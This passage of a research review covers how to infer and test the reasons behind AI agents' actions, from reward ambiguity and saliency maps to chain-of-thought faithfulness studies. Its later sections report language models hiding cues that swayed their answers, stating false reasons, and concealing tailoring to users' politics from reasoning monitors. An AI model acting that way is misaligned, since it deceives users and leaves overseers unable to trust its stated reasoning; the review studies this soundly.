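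Varying the map narrows the range of possible penalties. If builders lengthen the corridor a little at a time, a robot with a penalty of 0.1 will keep turning left while that route takes 27 steps or fewer, and will use the stairs when it takes 28. The penalty must then lie between 0.098 and 0.105. This calculation assumes that the robot is maximising its discounted reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such assumptions, even those that allow for random errors, are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

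An agent's beliefs are also hard to infer, even if its reward is known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B and has learned exactly what follows from each. They construct two internal models that both fit everything observed so far. Then patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under the first model, A now succeeds in 20% of cases and B in 80%, so the AI would choose B. Under the second, A succeeds in 80% and B in 40%, so it would choose A. An observer couldn't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has. The paper also gives conditions under which past behaviour does rule out a future choice, and these are easier to meet if the AI has learned the effects of its decisions in several environments.

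### Maximising a reward or minimising its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that observing an agent in enough environments can resolve the usual ambiguity about its preferences if it behaves optimally in all of them, and ask what happens without that assumption. They write about human preferences, but the mathematics applies equally to machines.

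They describe an agent as a reward R together with a planner p, a procedure that turns a reward into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Their first theorem states that any reward whatever is compatible with any policy. The proof is trivial: one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the policy in question. They then define a reversed planner, −p, which treats every reward as its negative. Giving the reversed planner a reversed reward restores the original policy:

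−p(−R) = p(R)

In the robot's case, a perfect maximiser that gains from deliveries and loses from stairs behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser that loses from deliveries and gains from stairs. Armstrong and Mindermann's other constructions fit the robot too:

| What the reward favours | Straight on | Left | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, and avoiding stairs | 0.76 | 0.84 | Takes the larger value |
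| Failed deliveries, and using stairs | −0.76 | −0.84 | Takes the smaller value |
| Whatever move the robot in fact makes | 0 | 1 | Takes the larger value |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a stored list of moves |

The first two accounts agree on every possible map, so lengthening the corridor or removing the stairs would not tell them apart. The other two can also match them if the third account's reward and the fourth's list cover every map.

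Preferring the simplest account doesn't reliably pick out the first one, although most people would reject the other three as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity as the length of the shortest program that generates both the planner and the reward. No account can be much shorter than the policy itself, since applying the planner to the reward generates the policy. The minimiser adds little more than two minus signs to the first account, and the last two accounts need only the policy and a few additional instructions. All four are therefore close to the minimum length. Including running time in the measure makes little difference.

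The argument has a weakness, which its authors acknowledge, because program length depends on the programming language and a contrived language could make any account the shortest. They restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, which can express operations such as reversing a sign in a short program. They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a human being would be longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify every bias. For a robot that plans well, the sensible account is short, roughly as simple as the degenerate ones. A trained network that makes many peculiar mistakes would be closer to the human case.

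The four accounts make the same predictions about the robot, so the choice between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict it. The choice does matter if an engineer copies the inferred reward into a new machine, because a machine that competently maximised the second reward would avoid deliveries and seek out stairs.

The choice may also matter to someone who wants the robot's real reasons, depending on what goals are. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts two philosophical positions. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has goals and beliefs if attributing them to it lets us predict its actions reliably. Jerry Fodor holds that they are real internal representations that cause its actions. The maximiser and the minimiser are equally good descriptions of one robot on Dennett's view, but on Fodor's at most one of them is correct, and we can't tell which from the robot's behaviour.

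Engineers do not seriously wonder whether their robot is a minimiser, because they know training reinforced actions that earned more reward. But they did not get that knowledge from the robot's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann think people who interpret one another must similarly rely on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

### Looking inside the network

All of these results limit the analyst to values or behaviour, but she may have access to more. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker example in which Alice calls Bob's bet. Alice may want his money and believe, from the cards, that his hand is weak, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is strong. If Alice were a readable program, one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above half. The other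 would estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it was below half. Reading the code would show which motive she had, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that.

Neural networks don't come with labelled variables, so researchers have to establish what the internal activity represents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a successful attempt with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's designers had not built in a planner or a model of the game. The researchers searched the network's activations for concepts relevant to planning and found plans that predicted the long-term effects of the agent's actions. When they altered these plans, the agent's behaviour changed.

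The Sokoban researchers recovered an intended outcome after training, from an agent with no special record of its expectations. This one case refutes the claim that no post-hoc method can work. It doesn't show that the method will work for every agent, because a network may not contain a plan, and researchers may not know which concepts to look for. Richens and colleagues also warn that when researchers train a second model to read a network's activations, it can be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the network, the second model or both. Altering the activations, as the Sokoban researchers did, helps to resolve that doubt.

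Some questions about an agent's beliefs may have no precise answer, even with full access to the agent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who says at work that she left her keycard at home. She may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Likewise, several descriptions of an AI's beliefs may predict its behaviour equally well, with no fact that makes one of them correct.

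The narrower impossibility claims still hold. A single action value can't identify the expectations behind it, however much an analyst may learn from other parts of the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also holds, because it concerns behaviour, and examining the network provides a different kind of evidence. The theorem still applies when an analyst changes the environment and watches the response, since the maximiser and the minimiser respond identically.

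For some agents, inspecting the internals does not help recover their reasons. If the delivery robot runs on a plain table of action values, that table is all an engineer can inspect. It would contain exactly the same numbers whether the robot had learned from a fixed penalty for using the stairs or a larger penalty for slipping. To find out which penalty was used, the engineer would need the reward code or a record made during training.

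## How do post-hoc explanations fare when they are checked against the agent?

Testing a proposed reason is easier than recovering an agent's reasons from scratch. An engineer needs only a working copy of the agent and a way to change what it observes. She uses the explanation to predict how the agent will act after a particular change, makes that change, runs the agent, and compares its action with the prediction. The delivery robot was tested this way, using altered maps of its building. A failed test shows that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, but an explanation that passes could still fail another test.

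Many explainers highlight parts of the input or score each part's importance, instead of producing sentences with such clear predictions. Researchers have to decide what that output predicts before they can test it.

### Three measures that can disagree

Let x be the input and s(x) the score that the network gives to the action it chose, such as the action's probability. Let R be the set of features that the explanation names. Write xᴿ for the input with only those features kept, and x⁻ᴿ for the input with those features removed. Two common measures are:

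sufficiency = s(x) − s(xᴿ)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x⁻ᴿ)

Sufficiency is the drop in the score when the network receives only the named features, and it should be low, while comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, and it should be high.

The robot that both avoids stairs and prefers carpet would turn left for either reason alone. At the junction it turns left with a probability of 0.95, and the explanation mentions only the stairs. With everything except the stairs blanked out, the probability is still 0.93, so sufficiency is 0.02. That score is almost perfect, because the stairs alone are enough to produce the turn. With the stairs removed and the carpet left in place, the probability is again 0.93, so comprehensiveness is also 0.02. For comprehensiveness that is almost the worst possible result, because the turn does not depend on the stairs.

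A third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every feature a number. Let φ be the list of those numbers and I a change that the tester subtracts from the input. Multiplying each feature's number by the amount of change in that feature, and adding up the results, gives φᵀI, the drop in the score that the explanation predicts. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over all the changes tested:

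infidelity = E[(φᵀI − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

If an explanation gives the stairs a score of 0.5, and removing them lowers the probability of a left turn by 0.6, the squared error for that change is 0.01, where a lower error is better.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, here called A to D, and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Three explanations assign different numbers to the features, and each names the two with its highest numbers.

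| Features named | Numbers for A, B, C, D | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The explanation that names A and B exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is zero. But A and B contribute little without C and D, and an input with only A and B scores 1. For the same reason, removing C and D lowers the score more than removing any other pair in the table.

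In the view of Shanklin and colleagues, a faithful explanation always makes an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but a highlighted set of features could mean either that the decision depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. They therefore don't name one measure as the right one, and instead propose three kinds of grounds for choosing: what the explanation is meant to explain, which rules govern its content, and what purpose it serves. For example, an engineer who plans to remove the stairs has good grounds to choose comprehensiveness, because she needs to know whether the turn depends on them.

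Their own case is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in score among the applicant's details, and reporting the details with the largest shares. Here the three grounds all favour a profile close to the pass mark. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, an official example compares applicants with those at or just above the pass mark, and the notice is supposed to show people where they fell short.

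The treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Scoring each detail by the effect of removing it alone would solve this problem, but it fails when either of two details is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the stairs and the carpet. Removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither receives any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave open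 how joint effects should be scored.

### What people read into saliency maps

A saliency map is a copy of the agent's visual input, coloured to show which pixels mattered to its output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made these maps for agents that play Atari games, partly to find out whether the agents were acting for the right reasons. Their method blurs a small circle of the screen, runs the network on the blurred picture, and measures how much its outputs change. It repeats this across the whole screen and colours the circles with the largest effects most strongly.

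The map therefore comes from running the agent on altered input, but the explanation is usually a sentence that somebody writes after looking at the map, such as "the agent has learned to aim at the tunnel". That sentence needs a separate test. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hardly testable. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that it had not.

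Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims that they had themselves drawn from saliency maps. They used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can move objects or change the score. Moving a wall of bricks produces an ordinary game screen, whereas blurring produces pictures that never occur in play, and a network's response to those may mean little. If a bright patch on the map shows that the agent has learned a concept such as "tunnel", the patch should move when the tunnel does.

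In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers, and a popular explanation of skilled agents is that they learn to aim for it. The tunnel was bright on the original map, but when the researchers shifted the wall sideways, it became fainter on the left and brighter on the right. Reflecting the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not reproduce the original pattern either. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent recognised tunnels in general. However, the researchers measured only brightness, not whether the agent still hit the ball towards the tunnel.

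The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character, and the agent may have used it to track its place in a memorised route. The researchers tested four changes to the displayed score. They reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, yet the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was significant in only one case. The map correctly marked the score as important to this agent, but it did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would do most harm.

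The researchers' third claim, based on watching Amidar, was that enemies became brighter as they approached the player. This would suggest that the agent watched for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship between distance and brightness was weak, and its direction varied among the five enemies. Moving enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but cannot establish them. They tested only two games and one training method. No one seems to have directly replicated the study, though later researchers have tested saliency maps in other ways.

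*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five methods of making saliency maps, using agents for four games. In one test, the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change greatly in this test. Maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer, although that layer has the greatest effect on the decision. This happened because the method's formula counts changes in the outputs for every action. When Huber and colleagues changed the formula to count only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer.

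In another test, they covered the whole screen and then uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. If the map is faithful, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. No method did well on every version of this test. One version used random pixels as the cover and measured how strongly the agent favoured its chosen action over the alternatives. In that version, random maps narrowly beat all the standard methods in two of the four games. The type of cover also affected how the methods ranked, since those that black out parts of the screen did best when the test used black too.

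Huber and colleagues also distinguished between bright patches that mark pixels affecting how much reward the agent expects whatever it does, and those that mark pixels affecting its preference for one action over another. Most methods highlighted the displayed score, which is a good guide to how well the game is going. SARFA, a method designed to isolate the chosen action, did not highlight the score in any of the maps they inspected. A map of expected reward could mislead someone who asks why the agent moved left, because she needs to know about its preference between actions.

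A map can mark the right objects and still give a viewer the wrong idea of why the agent acts as it does. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports maps that highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent was trying to send the ball past its opponent. The agent easily beat that opponent in the normal game, but when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agent could not return the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down, and the agent had learned to use that paddle to estimate the ball's height.

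An agent might also fail without the opponent's paddle because the picture looks unfamiliar. Blüml and colleagues therefore included a version of Pong in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball approaches the agent. Their HackAtari collection contains this and more than 200 other altered Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the originals. When they compared people with agents on 15 games, people's performance rose on 13 of the altered versions. IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that coped best with the changes, lost more than half of its performance on 10. Such a loss shows that the agent had relied on something that changed, but identifying it requires further experiments.

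### Why a decision tree can copy an agent without sharing its reasons

An engineer can avoid interpreting pictures by fitting a surrogate, such as a small decision tree, to the policy's recorded actions. The tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests, and she can read the path to any action. She usually judges the tree by its agreement with the policy, the share of states in which both produce the same action.

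In Pong, one tree might test whether the ball is above the agent's paddle, and another whether the opponent's paddle is above it. The opponent follows the ball, so the two tests nearly always give the same result, and both trees might match the agent's actions on 98% of recorded frames. Only the tree that tests the opponent's position would show what the agent relies on. Recording more ordinary games would not help the engineer choose between the trees, because she would need frames in which the ball and the opponent are at different heights, and a normal opponent rarely produces them.

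The vocabulary an engineer chooses can determine which reasons an explanation gives, before any rules are fitted to the agent's behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes a method that learns logical rules from an agent's behaviour, using terms a user supplies for the actions and the main features of the environment. If the user supplied "the ball is above the paddle" but no term for the opponent, the rules could mention only the ball, and they would still predict the agent well. The paper also notes that existing frameworks for evaluating explanations mostly suit models that make a single prediction, and do not transfer directly to policies that act in changing environments.

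Some surrogates imitate the model only for inputs close to a particular one. LIME, a popular method of this kind, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that LIME and a related method, SHAP, gave stable rankings of features for an ordinary classifier. This doesn't show that the rankings were faithful, since a method could give the same wrong ranking every time. For language-model agents that carry out tasks in many steps, the two methods could show which general kinds of behaviour went with success, but not what had gone wrong in a particular failed run. Checking each run's log against a list of requirements was more informative. Agents lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones.

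*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses no surrogate. It runs the policy itself on the states around the one in question, then reports the connected region in which the action stays the same and the smallest changes that produce a different action. Because the results come directly from the policy, they are exact within the method's scope. But the method only describes the surroundings of one state, and only in environments with discrete states. It also gives the engineer a list of changes instead of an explanation in words.

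### Language models as narrators of other agents

*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's recorded experience into text and has a language model summarise the agent's strategies, goals and typical failures. The summaries closely matched expert analyses, and users strongly preferred them to selected demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. Admoni warns that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as explanations become more abstract and fluent.

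The experiments in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* illustrate how far a fluent explanation can be from a faithful one. The researchers trained three agents with different rewards to play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. Diamond Seeker earned more for achievements related to diamonds, Item Hoarder earned more for a larger inventory, and Pacifist lost reward for attacking monsters. Anyone who knows the game can suggest a sensible reason for collecting wood, but a faithful explanation has to fit the particular agent. In one example, two agents choose the same action in the same state although they have learned different decision rules.

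The resulting test, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question. Ten questions ask why the agent acted as it did, 11 ask what it would do if something changed, 10 ask when it would do something, and 10 ask about its plans. For example, one asks why the agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword.

A second language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each prediction consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the state, and the action the agent should then take if the claim is true. If the explanation says that the agent attacks zombies because its health is high, the second model might lower the agent's health and predict what the agent will do instead of attacking. The researchers then run the agent on the altered states. The explanation's score is the fraction of predictions that match what the agent does.

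| How the explanation was produced | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, in a fixed sequence of steps | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, used freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Output of the tools, without a narrator | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model with tools, checking each claim | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

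The plain language model had knowledge of the game and received a description of the state, the chosen action and the agent's values for its top actions. Its prose was almost perfect, but about six out of seven predictions drawn from it were wrong. Adding tools for explaining the agent barely helped. Two of them, SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS (which picks out important moments from an episode), can give misleading evidence, and the language model restated that evidence confidently. The best baseline was the tools' unedited output, which was barely readable and scored only 0.20.

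### Checking each claim before the user sees it

The method that scored 0.46 is called Faithful Agentic XAI, or FAX. The language model plans which tools it needs, runs them, and writes a draft. It then checks the draft before it answers the user:

1. It splits the draft into separate claims, such as "the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron".
2. It looks for the evidence behind each claim. A claim needs a test if it rests on SHAP, on HIGHLIGHTS or on the language model's general knowledge of the game, or if it conflicts with the state.
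3. It plans tests whose outcomes the claim predicts, with up to three tool calls for each claim. At this stage it can use only two tools, a state editor and a search for small changes that alter the action. Both report what the agent itself does.
4. It runs the tests. For the pickaxe claim, it might remove the iron from the state and see whether the agent still makes the pickaxe.
5. It marks each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. The final answer can keep corroborated claims, drops or rewrites refuted ones, and either omits inconclusive claims or states them with a warning.

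The tests in step 4 treat a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the action unchanged. Comprehensiveness is based on the same standard and has the same weakness. For the robot that avoids stairs and also prefers carpet, the claim "it turned left to avoid the stairs" could fail the test although it is partly true, because the preference for carpet could still make the robot turn left. A false claim could also pass, because an edit may change several things at once.

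FAX also rewrites its draft, and the rewriting alone might have caused the improvement. To check, the researchers asked the language model to reflect on what to keep, revise or remove in the same drafts, without testing anything. The resulting explanations scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts. FAX scored 0.40 in this comparison instead of 0.46 because the evaluator writes new predictions each time. It beat reflection by 0.22 on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Unlike rereading a draft, running a test gives the language model new information about the agent. The researchers did not compare FAX with a narrator that ran equally many tests without aiming them at particular claims.

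### What a score of 0.46 means

The researchers describe a score of 0.46 as the accuracy of predictions under their procedure, which is suitable for comparing methods that share an evaluator. It does not mean that 46% of the statements in an explanation were true. The evaluator can misinterpret an explanation, propose an invalid change, or rely on its own assumptions about the game. When the researchers used a smaller language model as the evaluator, FAX's score fell to 0.28, still above the best baseline's 0.17.

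Explanations also face different tests, because the evaluator derives its predictions from each explanation's claims. An explanation with a few simple claims may be easier to confirm than one that describes the agent's whole strategy. The researchers therefore reported informativeness alongside faithfulness, and FAX did not improve its score by giving less information. But FAX may have had another advantage, since it tests its claims by editing states and the benchmark also scores them by editing states. If FAX reports that the agent goes to sleep when an edit makes the scene dark, the evaluator can repeat that as its prediction. In a separate experiment on tables of personal data, the researchers gave little weight to predictions copied from an explanation, but in Crafter they counted every correct prediction equally.

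The experiment with tables, which used programs that predict diabetes, loan risk and reoffending, also shows that an explanation can score well without describing the program. The language model without tools scored 0.74, slightly ahead of FAX at 0.70, on a test where guessing would score about 0.5. Common knowledge, such as the fact that high glucose suggests diabetes, was often enough for it to infer which way a prediction would move. Mayne and colleagues guard against this in their work on self-explanations by comparing results with and without the explanation. Common knowledge was much less useful for the three Crafter agents because their goals are unusual.

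The Crafter study had no human participants, so it is not known whether FAX's explanations would help a person predict the agent. The checks also increase the text the system uses per question from about 15,000 tokens to about 39,000. They work only if the language model can run the agent at will and edit states, and the owner of a commercial system may not allow this.

The checks also test only behaviour, so they cannot establish mechanistic faithfulness. FAX alters only what the agent observes, whereas the intervention test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) alters the internal state that an explanation refers to. FAX would therefore corroborate the same explanation for the delivery robot that compares route values and for its perfect behavioural copy.

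## Can a language model agent report its own reasons?

The narrators of the Crafter agents were separate programs that studied each agent from outside. When the agent is a language model, the same network can choose an action and explain it. An assistant that handles a company's purchases might order paper from Supplier B and then write "I chose B because it delivers fastest". This is a self-explanation, and the network that wrote it may have information that no outside narrator has.

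A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. As it computes each token, it can use internal results stored from earlier ones, so information about why the assistant preferred B may still be available when it writes its explanation. But the explanation may not use this information. The model learned from human writing, in which people often cite delivery times to justify their choice of supplier. It could produce the same sentence from that knowledge alone, much as the Frogger explainer produced remarks about trucks.

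Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the choice. An explanation written after an agent orders from Supplier B cannot have caused that order, though it may still report the cause correctly. A chain of thought may also be unfaithful, if the choice of Supplier B was in effect already determined and the text only justifies it.

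### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Their model wrote a few sentences of reasoning about each multiple-choice question. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. If the answer was the same with little or no reasoning, the rest had probably made no difference. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

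The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. One question states that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the people have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%. This was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

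On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning. A likely cause is that they could answer without it, since models relied on it most for tasks they found hard. Lanham and colleagues did not treat reliance as proof of faithfulness, and accepted that reasoning written to support an answer the model had already chosen could still be accurate.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

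A second kind of test checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions something known to have influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted cues that pushed models towards particular answers. Models of that period, such as GPT-3.5, often followed a cue without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They asked a factual question, then asked it again with an added cue such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They kept only cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning described the cue's influence, which required more than repeating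 the professor's opinion.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini reasoning model | Qwen reasoning model | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside one answer, as in earlier examples | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for one answer | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

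The reasoning models disclosed most cues more often than the other models did, but they still left out many influences. When a user objected by asking "Are you sure?", almost none of the models attributed their change of answer to the objection. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) also found low rates of disclosure, even when hints had clearly influenced the answers.

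Chua and Evans suggest that training explains the difference between the two kinds of model. Developers rewarded DeepSeek-R1 mainly for correct final answers, but trained older models with reward systems that scored the whole response, including its reasoning. Such a system might score a confident argument higher than an admission that the model had deferred to a professor. Chua and Evans could not obtain the real reward systems, so they asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses. It tended to give higher scores to those that hid the cue.

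In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, though any short account of a large computation omits something. They ran the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor cue, one model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts on almost 90% of questions, but the other two did so on fewer than 50%. For two less conspicuous cues, extra attempts made little difference.

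The 90% figure is consistent with a low rate of mentions per attempt. A model that mentions the professor in only 13% of independent attempts has a probability of 0.89 (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of doing so at least once in 16. The experiment shows that this model could report the cue, but someone who reads one explanation would usually not learn about it.

Zaman and Srivastava's other result supports the objection better. They found that a hint can affect the answer partly through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to produce arguments for D, which might then lead it to answer D. The written arguments would be part of the cause, but the reader would not know why the model had produced them.

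Some responses, however, omit the cue and also give a false reason, which can't be defended as merely incomplete. One of Chua and Evans's questions is which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. The correct answer is the Mississippian culture, but the professor favours the Hohokam. One response that switched to the professor's answer never mentioned him and stated that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders.

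Influences on an agent often arrive through its tools. The purchasing assistant might search old emails and find that a manager dislikes Supplier A. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in such situations. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can find out the user's political leanings. The researchers put this information either in the user's message or in a tool result, and presented it either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's leanings.

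They then took the answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded it less often when the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, even though the wording was identical. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often.

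Each question had only two sides, so some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, leaving no decision to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. Even so, a supervisor who reads only the chain of thought should expect to miss more of what an agent picks up from documents than of what its user tells it directly.

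### Contradictory answers without any hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the first. One pair is "Is the Ajay River south of Salar de Arizaro?" and "Is Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River?" The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes.

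When asked whether India is south of Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and one response explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether Argentina is south of India, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and one response argued that "south of" had no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each argument might persuade someone who saw only one question, but the model did not apply the same geographical rule to both.

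The researchers collected ten responses to each question from 15 leading models of the time. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to favour yes or no by at least five percentage points across similar questions. It also had to be less accurate on the question whose correct answer was the one it did not favour. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

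Another possible cause, which Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, is that different wording leads a model to recall different facts, and the model then really bases its answer on them. But they found that the network's internal activity partly encoded the leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began. A model that gave consistent answers and the same false reason for each would also pass their test, so a rate as low as 0.04% does not mean that the other 99.96% of explanations were faithful.

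### Predicting a model from its explanations

Mayne and colleagues argue that both kinds of test will become less informative as models improve. A model that ignores planted hints and rarely contradicts itself gives the tester few failures to examine, whether or not its explanations have become more faithful. They therefore measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

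The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. In the medical and business datasets, both cases in a pair came from the real data and differed in at most two details. Each model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models, the predictors, then predicted its answer to the second case.

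If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. The explanations add 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% would mean the explanations made predictions perfect, zero would mean they did not help, and a negative score would mean they made predictions less accurate.

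Explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This gave NSG scores of 11.0% to 36.5%, meaning that explanations from the best models eliminated about a third of the predictors' errors. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would score only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

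The average NSG also combines very different results, such as 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a vehicle will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. A preference for sparing the women would fit both choices, though two answers cannot establish that this was the reason. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

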